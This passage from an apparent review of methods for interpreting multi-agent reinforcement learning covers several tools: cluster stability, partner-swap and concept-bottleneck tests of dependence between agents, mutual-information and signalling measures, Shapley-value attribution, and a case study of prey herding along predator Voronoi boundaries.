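A quick way to check whether clusters are stable is to repeat the clustering with other random seeds. The adjusted Rand index compares two groupings by counting the pairs of trajectories that are together in both or apart in both, with a correction for chance. It is 1 if the groupings are identical and about 0 if they agree no more than random ones would. In *ExRole*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) sorted the turns of language-model agents that search for information as a team. When the number of clusters was not fixed in advance, they chose the number with the highest sum of silhouette score and this kind of stability. Omidshafiei and colleagues varied the size of MOHBA's hidden variables and the weight $\beta$, and the main clusters kept appearing. But in the cheetah, larger hidden variables tended to produce more group clusters, and a larger $\beta$ made clusters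 overlap more.

Even stable clusters may reflect accidents of a few training runs. To check, the analyst should hold out whole runs rather than randomly chosen trajectories. Each run of the two-agent game supplied 400 trajectories, many of which probably looked alike, so a random split would put near-copies on both sides. The analyst could instead build the clusters from 40 runs and see whether trajectories from the other ten fit them. A cluster whose trajectories all come from one run might still be a genuine but rare behaviour, and the analyst would need more runs to find out.

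The clusters should also relate to something the analyst can measure independently. Omidshafiei and colleagues divided the hill trajectories into five classes by how far apart the agents ended up. A small network given only information from the group variable picked the right class for 54% of the trajectories it had not trained on, compared with 20% for random guessing. The group variable therefore contained some information about how the agents spread out, but far from all of it.

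Blind labelling tests whether the investigator's names fit the clusters. Several people watch episodes and describe what the group is doing, without knowing which cluster each episode came from or what the investigator called it. Other people then try to sort new episodes using the names. If they can't, the names describe the examples the investigator happened to watch rather than the clusters. Some of the episodes should come from the edges of clusters, because the most central examples are the easiest to recognise.

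### When a name misleads

A description of a behaviour can sound convincing but be useless in practice. Yan and colleagues asked three experts to rate descriptions of how their Diplomacy player had changed during training, without telling them which method had produced each description. A language model had written some of the descriptions from summaries of the games, and the experts rated 90% of these as helpful. The researchers then tested whether descriptions helped other language models to tell early samples of play from late ones. Only 3 of the 14 summary-based descriptions did so reliably, compared with 26 of the 29 that came from groups of related sparse-autoencoder features.

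Descriptions from those features did not always help people, however. When 32 volunteers tried the same task, a description about dividing the map into spheres of influence raised accuracy by 52 percentage points, but one about switching to foreign languages lowered it by 28, partly because several samples contained no foreign languages. The short samples also disadvantaged the summary-based descriptions, many of which concerned strategies that develop over a whole game.

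Names can also make behaviours seem intentional, and simple counts can seem to confirm this. *Co-Evolving Complexity* (2025) defined four tactics for teams of attackers and defenders in advance, rather than finding them by clustering, and counted them over 100 training runs. The trained attackers used "flanking" in over 94% of episodes, while random agents hardly used any of the tactics, and the paper concludes that the trained agents used them deliberately. But the trained agents' episodes were over four times as long, at 83 steps on average. If a pattern had a 2% chance of occurring by accident at each step, it would appear in about a third of 20-step episodes and four fifths of 83-step ones. The random agents used the tactics so rarely that episode length can't explain the whole difference. A count per step would have been a fairer comparison, but it wouldn't show that the attackers intended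 to flank either.

*s³* (2026) studied a task where teams could stop early, so it divided the number of messages by the number of moves to compare episodes of different lengths. It also used fixed rules to sort about 155,000 teams of language-model agents by whether some agent stayed silent, any agent wrote directly to another, some agent broadcast more than once, or each agent broadcast exactly once. Rules like these give the same result every time, and each category's name describes exactly what was counted. They can't reveal a pattern that nobody thought to define, so they work best after researchers have used clustering to get ideas for what to count.

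Some recent studies test clusters by putting them to use. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) compressed recordings of a cooking game much as MOHBA did, clustered the results and trained an agent to cooperate with partners from each cluster. During a game, the agent predicts its partner's next action under each cluster and adapts to the cluster whose predictions are most accurate. It does not need names for the clusters. It outperformed earlier methods overall with unfamiliar agents and also worked well with people, so the clusters must have captured differences that matter for cooperation.

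Liu and colleagues turned their clusters into roles for new teams and named the roles with fixed templates. On one set of questions, teams with these roles gave exactly the right answer 31.5% of the time, compared with 20% for the best of the alternatives, which included random roles and the same roles shuffled among the agents. Some of the gain may have come from a change in how training credited individual turns. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues changed only the role names in the instructions of an already trained model, and its answers did not reliably improve.

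## Testing whether the agents depend on one another

A behaviour cluster shows what a team does together, but the agents may not be responding to one another at all. A team can score highly even if one agent does all the work, or if each does its own job and ignores the rest. Agents may also follow habits that happened to fit together in training, as the racing drones did. The most reliable way to tell these cases apart is to change something about one agent and measure the effect on the team.

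### Comparing a pair with its parts

The simplest test is to replace an agent's partner. Atif, Atif and colleagues (2026) did this in *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* with two predators that hunt two prey on a small grid. All four agents learned over 200,000 episodes. A predator can catch a prey alone, so the task allows teamwork but doesn't require it.

After training, Atif and colleagues replayed the two predators together, then each of them with a partner that moved at random. Let $C(1,2)$ be the trained pair's captures per step, and let $r$ stand for a random predator. The gain from hunting together is

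$$G = C(1,2) - C(1,r) - C(r,2) + C(r,r).$$

Suppose two random predators make 0.02 captures per step, either trained predator makes 0.06 with a random partner, and the trained pair makes 0.10. Compared with the random pair, each trained predator adds 0.04 and the trained pair adds 0.08. The pair adds only the sum of the two individual contributions, so the gain is zero, as it would be if the predators hunted separately. If the trained pair made 0.13 captures per step, the gain would be 0.03.

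On a grid five cells wide, Atif and colleagues tested 24 combinations of learning method, speed and stamina. In 20 of them, both trained predators were close to the prey at the moment of capture more often than predators moving at random. However, the trained predators stood on opposite sides of the prey less often than random ones in 21 combinations. They did so reliably more often in only two, and that difference disappeared when they stopped making the 10% random moves left over from training. Two predators that each chased the nearest prey would produce much the same pattern, although an observer who saw both close to the prey at capture would probably call it pack hunting.

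A random partner is a fair substitute here because agents can share a cell and so can't block each other. If they couldn't share cells, a random partner could get in the way in a narrow corridor, which would make the trained pair look better by comparison. A positive gain doesn't show how the partner matters, since two agents with fixed habits that fit together would also produce one.

### Concept bottleneck policies

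A more precise test is to corrupt one agent's information about another. Grupen designed concept bottleneck policies partly for this purpose. An ordinary policy goes straight from an observation to an action, but a concept bottleneck policy takes two steps:

$$\hat{c}_i = f_i(o_i), \qquad a_i \sim \pi_i^{\text{act}}(\cdot \mid \hat{c}_i).$$

The first network, $f_i$, converts agent $i$'s observation $o_i$ into estimates $\hat{c}_i$ of named facts, called concepts, such as where a teammate is. The second network, $\pi_i^{\text{act}}$, chooses the action $a_i$ using only those estimates.

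Grupen trained such policies on games from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent tests made by DeepMind. Each agent received its own position and orientation and a picture of the five-by-five block of cells around it. The simulator supplied the true value $c_j$ of each concept during training, which minimised

$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + \lambda \sum_j L_j(c_j, \hat{c}_j).$$

$L_{\text{RL}}$ is the usual reinforcement learning loss, which trains the policy to earn more reward. $L_j$ measures the error in estimating concept $j$. It uses squared error for quantities such as position and a logarithmic penalty for yes-or-no facts such as whether a teammate is carrying soup. Accurate estimates earn no reward, so the agents have no incentive to stay where the facts are easy to estimate.

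When the weight $\lambda$ was 0.5 or lower, the policies earned as much reward as ordinary ones. When it was 5 or higher, learning to estimate the concepts overwhelmed learning to earn reward, and the agents earned no reward in all but the easiest setting.

To test whether an agent depends on a concept, Grupen replaced its estimate with an uninformative value $\bar{c}_j$, such as zero, throughout an episode. The effect is the average reward lost:

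$$\text{Effect}_j = \mathbb{E}[R \mid \hat{c}_j] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid \bar{c}_j],$$

where $R$ is the total reward. If a team normally earns 80 points but earns 10 when agent 1's estimates about agent 2 are useless, agent 1's behaviour depends heavily on those estimates. If the team still earns 80, agent 1 wasn't using them for anything that affected the reward.

### Coordinating cooks and lazy cooks

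In the cooking game, two agents make tomato soup by putting three tomatoes in a pot, waiting 20 steps, pouring the soup into a dish and delivering it. Grupen trained ten teams in a kitchen with ingredients and tools on both sides, so that either agent could cook alone. In one team, one agent carried tomatoes to the pot while the other handled the dishes. When Grupen corrupted the agents' estimates about their teammates, this team's reward collapsed. In another team, each agent cooked on its own side, and the same intervention did not reduce the reward.

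He repeated the test in a kitchen where a counter separates the agents and each can reach only some of the ingredients. The reward fell almost to zero for every team. This is a useful check on the method because neither agent can make soup alone in this layout.

Grupen then corrupted one estimate at a time in the coordinating teams. Surprisingly, the reward fell only when he corrupted the estimate of the teammate's orientation. This might have happened because the network received a value that it had never received in training, so he recorded which way each teammate usually faced and substituted the estimate that normally went with that direction, but the reward still fell. When he retrained teams without orientation among the concepts, they relied mainly on whether the teammate was carrying soup. Grupen suggests that this dependence on a single signal is one reason trained agents often fail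 with unfamiliar partners.

Corrupting estimates one at a time can miss the importance of a concept if the agent can use another in its place. For example, if a teammate's position and the object it carries provide the same information, the agent can still use one when the other is corrupted, so neither appears to matter. An investigator could check for this by corrupting estimates in pairs.

A similar test can expose a lazy agent, one that adds nothing to the team's reward. Grupen corrupted each agent's estimates about itself, including its own position, which should ruin any useful work. When both agents were contributing, the reward fell sharply. When one agent never moved, disabling it made no difference. In a third team, only one agent was productive but the two shared a workspace, and the intervention caused a small loss. This may mean that the less productive agent helped a little,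 or that it got in the way once it was disoriented, so the size of the loss isn't a pure measure of contribution. (In larger teams, where contributions overlap, Shapley values offer a more systematic way to divide the credit.)

### Attackers, defenders and freeloaders

Grupen also applied the method during training, in a two-against-two grid version of Capture the Flag. The blue team was winning at checkpoint 45, but by checkpoint 55 the red team had learned to score. At that point, one red agent depended only on its estimates of itself, one blue agent and its own team's flag. The other red agent depended on its estimates of every agent and both flags. Grupen inferred that the first was defending the base and the second was attacking, which matched a recording of the game.

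This evidence comes from one stage of one training run, but it shows how the test can suggest roles for an investigator to look for in the recordings. The test only works once a team earns some reward that the intervention could reduce. Early in training, the red team's reward was zero with or without the intervention.

The effects are harder to interpret when agents have their own rewards. In the clean-up game, an agent earns 1 point for each apple it eats, but apples stop growing if nobody cleans a polluted river. Grupen added 0.01 points for cleaning because agents otherwise took much longer to learn to clean. When he corrupted the agents' estimates, the rewards of agents 1 and 2 rose and fell together. The agents also stood idle more often and ended up closer together, which suggested that they normally coordinated their movements.

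To test whether the agents depend on one another, Grupen ran every intervention on every agent and used a regression to link interventions with similar effects. There was no link between agent 1's estimates about agent 2 and agent 2's estimates about agent 1. The strongest link was between agent 1's estimate of the nearest pollution's location and its estimate of agent 4's orientation.

The reason was visible in the recording, where agent 4 regularly left the apples to clean the river and agent 1 moved in to eat the apples that grew where agent 4 had been. When Grupen corrupted either estimate, agent 1 went the wrong way and collided with agent 2. Agent 1 therefore depended on agent 4, while agent 2 was only in its way. The regression alone could not have shown this difference, because it only identifies interventions with similar effects.

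### Information that leaks past the concepts

These conclusions assume that each estimate contains only the information its name suggests. But because the two networks train together, the first could learn to encode extra information in an estimate. For example, it might shift the teammate's estimated position 0.1 cells to the left whenever the soup is ready, and the second network could learn to use this signal. An investigator who corrupted the position estimate would then wrongly conclude that the teammate's position mattered.

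To test for leakage, Grupen replaced all the estimates with the true values from the simulator. True values contain no hidden signals, so policies that relied on such signals should earn less reward. In the clean-up game, the reward fell very slightly, which suggests that a little information leaked. Grupen also trained a version in which the reward could not change the first network, so that training for reward could not produce hidden signals there. In the basic kitchen, this version earned about as much reward as the original.

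An agent may respond to a fact about its teammate only because that fact indicates something else. For example, if a teammate always faces the pot when the soup is ready, the agent could use the teammate's orientation to tell when the soup is ready. It would then depend on its teammate only as a source of information. The investigator could test this by turning the teammate away from the pot when the soup is ready and seeing what the agent does.

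If the agents already have ordinary policies, the investigator can instead corrupt the part of the observation that shows the teammate, although this is harder when the observation is an image.

### Measuring dependence between moves

Some tests need only recordings. Instantaneous coordination, a measure that Grupen took from earlier work on social influence, is the mutual information between one agent's action and another agent's next action:

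$$I(A_i; A_j) = \sum_{a_i, a_j} P(a_i, a_j) \log_2 \frac{P(a_i, a_j)}{P(a_i)\,P(a_j)}.$$

Here $a_i$ is agent $i$'s action at one step and $a_j$ is agent $j$'s action at the next. Suppose each agent goes left half the time and right half the time. If agent $j$ always copies agent $i$'s last move, the measure is 1 bit. If it copies 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise, the measure is 0.28 bits. If the moves are unrelated, the measure is 0 bits.

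Grupen used this measure on three pursuers chasing an evader across a field whose opposite edges connect, so they could not corner it. Training started with the pursuers slightly faster than the evader and gradually slowed them down. They learned to catch it even at half its speed, and as they became slower, their instantaneous coordination rose to as much as 0.375 bits per step.

He compared them with three other groups: one that chased the evader in a straight line, one that encircled it by a fixed formula, and one that trained in the same way but without observing teammates. None exceeded 0.15 bits, and none could catch the evader when moving at 0.8 times its speed or slower. The pursuers that could not observe each other had learned fixed roles, each always approaching from the same side. This worked while they were fast enough, but they could not adjust to a teammate's position during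 the chase.

A shared cause can inflate the measure even when neither agent responds to the other. Suppose a target stays on the left or the right for a while, and each of two agents independently moves towards it 90% of the time. Their moves match with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, which gives 0.32 bits, nearly as much as Grupen's pursuers.

Something similar happened with the pursuers that chased in a straight line. They ignored each other completely, but their score rose slightly at low speeds. Grupen found that they formed a triangle around the evader for 60 steps, only because each was running towards it from a different side. He called this "phantom coordination".

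The group trained without observing teammates is therefore the most useful comparison, since its members could affect one another only through the evader. The pursuers with a full view scored higher, which is good evidence that they responded to each other. However, the two groups also moved differently, so the difference in scores doesn't measure this response exactly. A stronger test would be to give a trained pursuer a false position for one teammate and see whether it changes course.

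The usual remedy for a shared cause is to compare moves made in the same situation. In the example with the target, this would reduce the measure to zero. Atif and colleagues took this approach but found that their measure still rose when predators reacted to the same circumstances without responding to each other. On a larger grid, when several actions seemed equally good, some predators took the first one on a list, which was a move to the right. The measure was higher for these predators than for those that broke ties at random in all 12 combinations of method and setting, but the pair's gain never passed the test for coordination.

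The measure can also be too low. If one cook fills the pot and the other collects the soup 20 steps later, their moves from one step to the next may be almost unrelated, although neither could finish the job alone.

### Signalling and listening

Agents that send messages can appear to communicate when they don't. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) distinguish signalling from listening. An agent signals if its messages depend on what it observes or does, and listens if the messages it receives change its behaviour.

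In one study, agents learned to play simple games in which each agent could send a message before picking an option, and a table determined the payoffs. In some cases, an agent's message predicted its own next choice but had no effect on the other agent. This can happen by accident if a network computes the message and the choice from the same internal activity. Mutual information between an agent's messages and its own actions therefore shows that the agent is signalling, but not that the agents are communicating.

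To test whether an agent listens to other agents, an investigator can replace the messages it receives with messages from other episodes, which are realistic but unrelated to the current episode. If the agent's actions stay the same, it isn't listening. If its actions change but the team's reward doesn't, it is listening to something that doesn't matter for the task. The same test would suit language models that negotiate in the game Diplomacy.

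Gross and colleagues tested agents on a game that suits this distinction well. A speaker that cannot move knows which landmark is the goal, and a listener that cannot speak has to go there. The rates they report imply that the listener finished nearest to a wrong landmark in about 66% of episodes. The standard game has three landmarks, so a listener that ignored the speaker would do so about 67% of the time. The final position is only a rough guide to the listener's behaviour, but somebody should scramble the messages before describing these agents as communicating.

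### Different processes behind equal scores

Process measures track what happens between agents as they work towards a result. In *Coordination Matters*, Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026) built a simulation in which agents choose tasks on a map, travel to them and carry them out. If several agents choose the same task, the nearest one gets it and the others lose a turn. Cardei and colleagues counted these conflicts, the lost turns and the number of different tasks that agents took on, and measured the rate at which agents finished tasks.

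The researchers trained teams with nine learning methods, using five random seeds per method, and compared pairs of methods in nine versions of the simulation. Of 276 comparisons, 121 were between methods whose average rewards differed by 1% or less. In 31 of these, one method's teams had at least twice as many conflicts as the other's, and in 38, one method's teams lost at least twice as many turns. Nine pairs differed by a factor of five or more on at least one of the two measures.

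A large ratio can still have small consequences, since an agent that loses a conflict misses only one turn. Cardei and colleagues retrained three of the methods with a penalty for each agent that lost a conflict. The rate of conflicts fell by 22.4%, 11.7% and 3.8%, but the reward for the task itself changed by less than 0.4%. Someone who cares only about finishing the tasks could reasonably ignore these conflicts. They would matter more if two robots that chose the same task might collide.

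Process measures can mislead when used alone. In a simulated warehouse with four robots, one method's teams had 0.16% of their movements cancelled because robots blocked each other, compared with 2.27% for another method. But this was largely because they got very little done, making only 0.12 deliveries per episode compared with the other method's 2.7.

These measures also describe coordination without showing what causes it. A team may have few conflicts because its agents watch each other's choices, or because each agent has learned to take tasks from a different part of the map. To tell which, an investigator would still have to change a partner or corrupt some information.

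### Finding the situations where coordination fails

A team that usually coordinates may fail in a few situations, which average scores and average process measures both hide. To find these, Gross and colleagues measure how far teammates' reward estimates disagree at the start of an episode. For a starting state $s$, let $V_i(s)$ be agent $i$'s estimate for its best available action. The total disagreement is

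$$D(s) = \sum_{i<j} |V_i(s) - V_j(s)|.$$

They used 25 trial episodes to set a threshold for $D(s)$ that roughly 10% of random starting positions would exceed, then simulated only those positions. Calculating $D(s)$ requires one pass through each agent's network and no simulation, so skipping a position takes almost no computation.

An episode counted as a failure if its reward was among the lowest 5% for random starting positions. Gross and colleagues tried the method with random positions and with a genetic algorithm that searched for positions with low rewards. It worked particularly well in the speaker-and-listener game when each agent had its own network:

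| Choice of starting positions | Episodes run | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 25,000 | 1,250 | 5.0% |
| Random, large disagreement only | 4,310 | 491 | 11.4% |
| Genetic algorithm | 25,000 | 2,691 | 10.8% |
| Genetic algorithm, large disagreement only | 4,444 | 1,008 | 22.7% |

The method didn't help in a game where a knight and a wizard fight zombies. There, 85% of failures with a shared network and 63% with separate networks involved no large disagreement at any step. The method could also do worse than random selection when agents were poorly trained. In a game where two agents have to cover two landmarks, partly trained agents with a shared network failed in as few as 2.7% of the selected episodes, compared with 5% of random ones. Their reward estimates were probably still too inaccurate for disagreements to be informative.

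When fully trained agents with separate networks played the landmark game, only 22% of failures started with a large disagreement, but another 59% developed one later. Checking the estimates throughout an episode would catch many of these later cases, but it would also raise many false alarms, since 38% of successful episodes exceeded the threshold at some point. With a shared network, disagreements during the episode were no more common in failures than in successes.

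A low reward doesn't prove that coordination failed, because one agent may have played badly. In the landmark game with separate networks, agents collided in 48% of failed episodes and 22% of the others, so many failures involved no collision. An investigator who has saved the simulator's state could restart a failed episode and replace each agent in turn with one from another training run. If the team succeeds whichever agent is replaced, the two original agents probably made choices that were each reasonable but incompatible.

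### Choosing a test

An investigator with saved networks should start by swapping the agents' partners, because this works with any kind of policy. If the team achieves no more than its members would separately, the investigator can usually explain each agent on its own. If it achieves more, the investigator should then give one agent false but realistic information about its teammate during an episode. When that agent's behaviour changes and the reward falls, it is responding to the information. When nothing changes, the two agents may only have habits that fit together.

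Concept bottleneck policies make this second step more precise, but they are worth using only if the investigator can retrain the team and knows which facts are likely to matter. For agents that send messages, scrambling the messages serves the same purpose. Disagreement between reward estimates is most useful for a well-trained team that fails occasionally. An investigator who has only recordings must rely on process measures and mutual information, preferably comparing the results with those from agents that could not observe each other. The investigator should then claim only that the agents' actions are related.

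## Tracing a group pattern back to what each agent sees

When an agent responds to others, an investigator still has to find out which of its observations matter, and how the responses of many agents produce the group's pattern. A common tool for the first task is the Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way to divide a group's earnings among its members.

### Dividing what a group earns

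Suppose agent 1 earns 4 points alone, agent 2 earns 2 alone, and the two earn 10 together. If agent 1 starts and agent 2 joins, agent 1 adds 4 points and agent 2 adds 6. In the opposite order, agent 2 adds 2 and agent 1 adds 8. An agent's Shapley value is the average of what it adds over all orders of joining. Agent 1's Shapley value is therefore (4 + 8) / 2 = 6 points, and agent 2's is (6 + 2) / 2 = 4.

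For $n$ agents, the value of agent $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big],$$

where $N$ is the whole group, $C$ is any coalition that leaves out agent $i$, and $v(C)$ is what that coalition earns. The fraction is the proportion of joining orders in which exactly the members of $C$ come before agent $i$.

Shapley proved that only this division meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, members who add the same to every coalition get the same share, a member who never adds anything gets nothing, and a member's share in two combined games is the sum of its shares in each. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* illustrates the result with a parliament in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Any two parties together have a majority, so each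 party's Shapley value is one third. Similarly, a robot that only holds a door open could get as large a share as the robots that carry the load.

### Which agents earn the team's reward

In *Collective eXplainable AI*, Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2021) used Shapley values to measure how much each member of a trained team contributes. Here $v(C)$ is the team's reward when only the agents in $C$ follow their trained policies. The other agents can stand still, move at random or copy the actions of a trained teammate.

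The number of possible coalitions grows from 32 with five agents to more than a million with 20, so Heuillet and colleagues sampled coalitions at random. For each agent, they ran one episode with a random coalition that included it and another with a substitute in its place, then averaged the difference over 1,000 pairs. With five agents, this took about ten hours on an ordinary processor. In a game where three predators chase a prey, the sampled values differed from the exact ones by 5% on average.

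They also tested six agents that gather apples from trees, which stop producing if the agents strip them bare. Five agents contributed about equally, but the sixth had a Shapley value near zero. In recordings, it wandered without picking any apples. When the researchers removed it, the team's reward stayed at about 450 points.

A Shapley value always depends on what the agent is compared with, and the choice of substitute made a large difference here. Shapley values were about 73 points lower on average when the substitutes moved at random than when they stood still. Heuillet and colleagues prefer motionless substitutes because random ones disrupt the game, for example by stripping trees. But random substitutes probably also pick some apples by accident. This would lower the Shapley values, because exact values add up to the full team's reward minus what a team of substitutes would earn.

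These values are averages over many episodes, so they can't explain one episode or one action. Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues (2025) adapted the idea to individual moves in *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They applied the agents' moves one at a time and measured how each move changed the teammates' policies, including how certain the teammates were about what to do next. In one task, all the agents had to surround an apple. After one agent stepped into place beside the apple, its teammates became more certain of their moves, and the critics' reward estimates rose.

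The method needs no reward signal, but greater certainty isn't always good for an agent. In a game of tag, the prey's expected reward was low when predators approached, yet they became more certain of their moves, possibly because they had only one way left to run.

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) uses the same idea to train a team of language-model agents. Each agent's credit is the team's score minus the score when that agent's part is masked out. This requires only one comparison per agent, but the credits may not add up to the team's score. In the two-agent example, agent 1 would get 10 − 2 = 8 points and agent 2 would get 10 − 4 = 6, for a total of 14 when the team scored 10.

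### Which inputs shape an action

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which divides a model's output among its inputs. When investigators apply it to a policy, the numbers in the observation replace the agents, and the action replaces the reward. Suppose a robot turns at 0.1 radians per second on average but is now turning at 0.4. SHAP might attribute 0.25 of the 0.3 difference to a nearby opponent's position, 0.08 to a wall and −0.03 to a teammate's heading.

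Inputs need substitutes too. SHAP usually takes them from other recorded observations and averages the results:

$$v(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi(o_C, O_{\bar{C}})\big].$$

Here $o_C$ stands for the inputs that keep their current values, and $O_{\bar{C}}$ for the remaining inputs, whose values come from the other recordings. The policy $\pi$ returns the action.

Replacing some inputs while keeping the rest can create observations that could never occur. If an agent receives a list of opponents sorted by distance, replacing only the first entry may put the "nearest" opponent further away than the second. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, compare this approach with one that uses only substitutes that fit the remaining inputs. The second approach keeps observations realistic, but it can give credit to an input that the model never uses. For example,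 they trained a model to predict deaths without body mass index, which still got credit because it was correlated with inputs that the model did use.

Chen and colleagues recommend the first approach for explaining a particular model and the second for learning about the process that produced the data. An investigator explaining a policy would therefore normally choose the first, and should check how many of the mixed observations are impossible.

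The contributions can rarely be calculated exactly, because 36 inputs have about 69 billion subsets. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes training a separate model to predict the contributions for any state, so they don't have to be estimated again each time.

### Agents that see images

For agents that receive images, researchers often use saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the agent's output. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined 46 claims based on such maps in 11 reinforcement learning papers. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but the papers supported only three claims with further experiments.

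Atrey and colleagues then tested some explanations themselves. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. A saliency map highlighted a gap in the bricks, suggesting that the agent had learned to aim at gaps. If so, the map should have highlighted the gap wherever it was. But when they moved the bricks sideways, or mirrored the bricks, ball and paddle together, the highlighting changed.

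In another game, Amidar, the displayed score was often as prominent in the saliency map as the player's character. When the researchers altered the score in four different ways, the agent's performance fell by different amounts, but the map hardly changed. They concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting explanations but can't confirm them.

Researchers have since begun to use these maps more systematically. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, studies patterns in what agents attend to. The maps are still hard to check. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) points out that a common check, which alters the highlighted regions and measures how the output changes, gives results that depend on what replaces those regions.

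### Prey that learned to herd

*Predator-prey survival pressure is sufficient to evolve swarming behaviors* (Li, Li and Zhao, 2023) traces a group pattern in simulated predators and prey from the agents' inputs to the movement of the whole group. A predator receives 1 point when it touches a prey, and the prey loses 1. Both also receive small penalties for accelerating and turning. The reward has no terms for neighbours, distances or alignment.

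Each agent chooses a forward acceleration and a turning rate. It observes its own position, velocity and heading, and the relative positions and headings of up to six predators and six prey, sorted by distance. All the prey share one policy network, and all the predators share another. In the basic version, the arena has no walls, and an agent that leaves one side reappears on the opposite side.

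Li and colleagues trained three predators and ten prey for 2,000 episodes. The average distance from a prey to its nearest neighbour fell from 22% to about 19% of the largest possible distance. Alignment between neighbours rose from 0.65 to about 0.82. An alignment of 1 means that neighbours face the same way, and random headings give 0.64. When the prey trained without predators, neither number changed. The predators were therefore necessary for herding to develop in this simulation, but this result doesn't explain how the trained prey form a herd.

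Biologists have proposed several reasons for herding. *Predator confusion is sufficient to evolve swarming behavior* (2012) used evolutionary search to show that prey can evolve to swarm if moving groups confuse predators. *Evolution of swarming behavior is shaped by how predators attack* (2013) examined W. D. Hamilton's selfish herd hypothesis, in which each animal tries to keep others between itself and the predator. Li and colleagues suggested a simpler possibility, that predators squeeze prey into the remaining space.

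### What makes the prey turn

To explain the herding, Mi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards*, first applied SHAP to observations from 50 trained prey over 500 time steps, taking substitute input values from 100 random observations. The nearest predator's relative position had the most influence on the prey's turning, while no input had much influence on acceleration.

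They then fixed the acceleration at its maximum without retraining the prey, which still formed compact groups. The prey therefore don't need to vary their acceleration to herd, though they do need to accelerate, since prey that never accelerated could not gather. SHAP divides only the difference between an action and its average among the agent's inputs, so if the prey nearly always accelerate hard, there is almost no difference to divide.

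The predator's horizontal and vertical positions received different SHAP values, which is odd because neither direction is special in an arena without walls. Mi and colleagues suggest that the recorded data favoured some directions, and that the effect of a position depends on the rest of the situation. The policy could also have a directional bias. An investigator could test this by rotating recorded situations by 90 degrees and giving them to the policy again. If the prey's turning changed, the policy would be biased.

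Mi and colleagues also retrained the prey without certain inputs and tested them with 20 random seeds. Prey that could not observe their neighbours' headings still aligned and moved as a group, but prey that could not observe relative positions showed no coordination.

They interpret this as evidence that relative position causes the coordination and heading does not. But retraining produces a different policy, so it shows what information the prey need to learn the behaviour, not what the original policy uses. The original prey may have relied on their neighbours' headings, and the retrained prey may have found another way to align. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* raises the same objection to using retrained policies as substitutes in Shapley calculations.

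An experiment with image classifiers shows how large the difference can be. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of each image with a uniform value. The accuracy of a classifier trained on normal images fell from about 77% to 0.5%, but new classifiers trained on the altered images reached 63.5%, because the remaining 10% was enough to learn from.

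The fall to 0.5% doesn't prove that the original classifier needed all those pixels either, because the altered images were unlike anything in its training. For the prey, another useful test would be to keep the original policy but replace neighbours' headings with ones recorded at other moments. Like Grupen's interventions on concepts, this would test the policy that produced the behaviour, and the false headings would at least be realistic.

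The result for relative positions is less surprising, because without them the prey cannot tell where the predators are and can hardly learn to avoid them. Removing only the other prey's positions would show more about the herd.

### The agent response map

To connect each prey's turning to the herd, Mi and colleagues developed the agent response map. They freeze the simulation and place an imaginary prey at points across the whole arena, one at a time. At each point, the program works out what the prey would observe, feeds this to the trained policy and colours the point by the resulting turning rate. The real agents cannot observe the imaginary prey, so it doesn't change their behaviour.

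The map showed lines where the turning rate changed abruptly, and the real prey gathered along them. The lines matched the boundaries of the predators' Voronoi diagram, which divides space into regions according to which predator is nearest. Points on a boundary are equally far from two predators.

Suppose two predators are 4 units apart and a prey is directly between them, 1.9 units from the left one and 2.1 from the right one. If the prey flees the nearer predator, it moves right, towards the midpoint. Once it passes the midpoint, the right predator is nearer, so the prey turns back. Prey that all respond this way will collect along the line equally far from both predators, even if none of them is trying to join the others.

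### How well the boundary explains the herd

Mi and colleagues first checked how sharply the turning rate changes across the map. This gradient was about 40 near the boundaries and below 5 elsewhere. They conclude that the prey have learned the geometry of the arena.

However, much of this contrast could come from how the prey receive their observations. The list of predators is sorted by distance, so its first entry switches from one predator to another at the boundary. In the example above, the nearest predator's position would jump from 2 units on the left to 2 units on the right. Any policy that depends strongly on the first entry would probably change its output there, whether or not it had learned anything about boundaries. Drawing the same map for an untrained network would help test this. If the lines appeared there too, the gradient would be weak evidence of what the prey had learned.

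The prey's actual movements are better evidence. While the predators stood still, the prey's average distance from the boundary settled at about 0.05. If the arena was two units wide, as in the study by Li and colleagues, that is 2.5% of its width. In three rule-based flocking models, the average distance settled at about 0.10. When the researchers gave the agents a sudden push, the trained prey stayed within 0.15 of the boundary and soon returned, while the agents in all three models went beyond 0.15.

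The prey also followed the boundary when it shifted. After 100 time units, Mi and colleagues let the predators move for 50 units and then stopped them again. The distance fluctuated during the chase and recovered within 30 seconds after the predators stopped. When the predators were twice as fast as the prey, the prey strayed further and took longer to return.

These tests support the claim that the prey converge on the boundary, but the comparison with flocking models is a fairly weak test. The best-known rules in those models have each animal respond to its neighbours, for example by matching their direction or keeping a certain distance from them. A harder test would be to compare the trained prey with a rule that turns each prey away from the nearest predator. If that rule produced the same behaviour, fleeing would be enough to explain why the prey converge on the boundary, without supposing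 that they aim for it.

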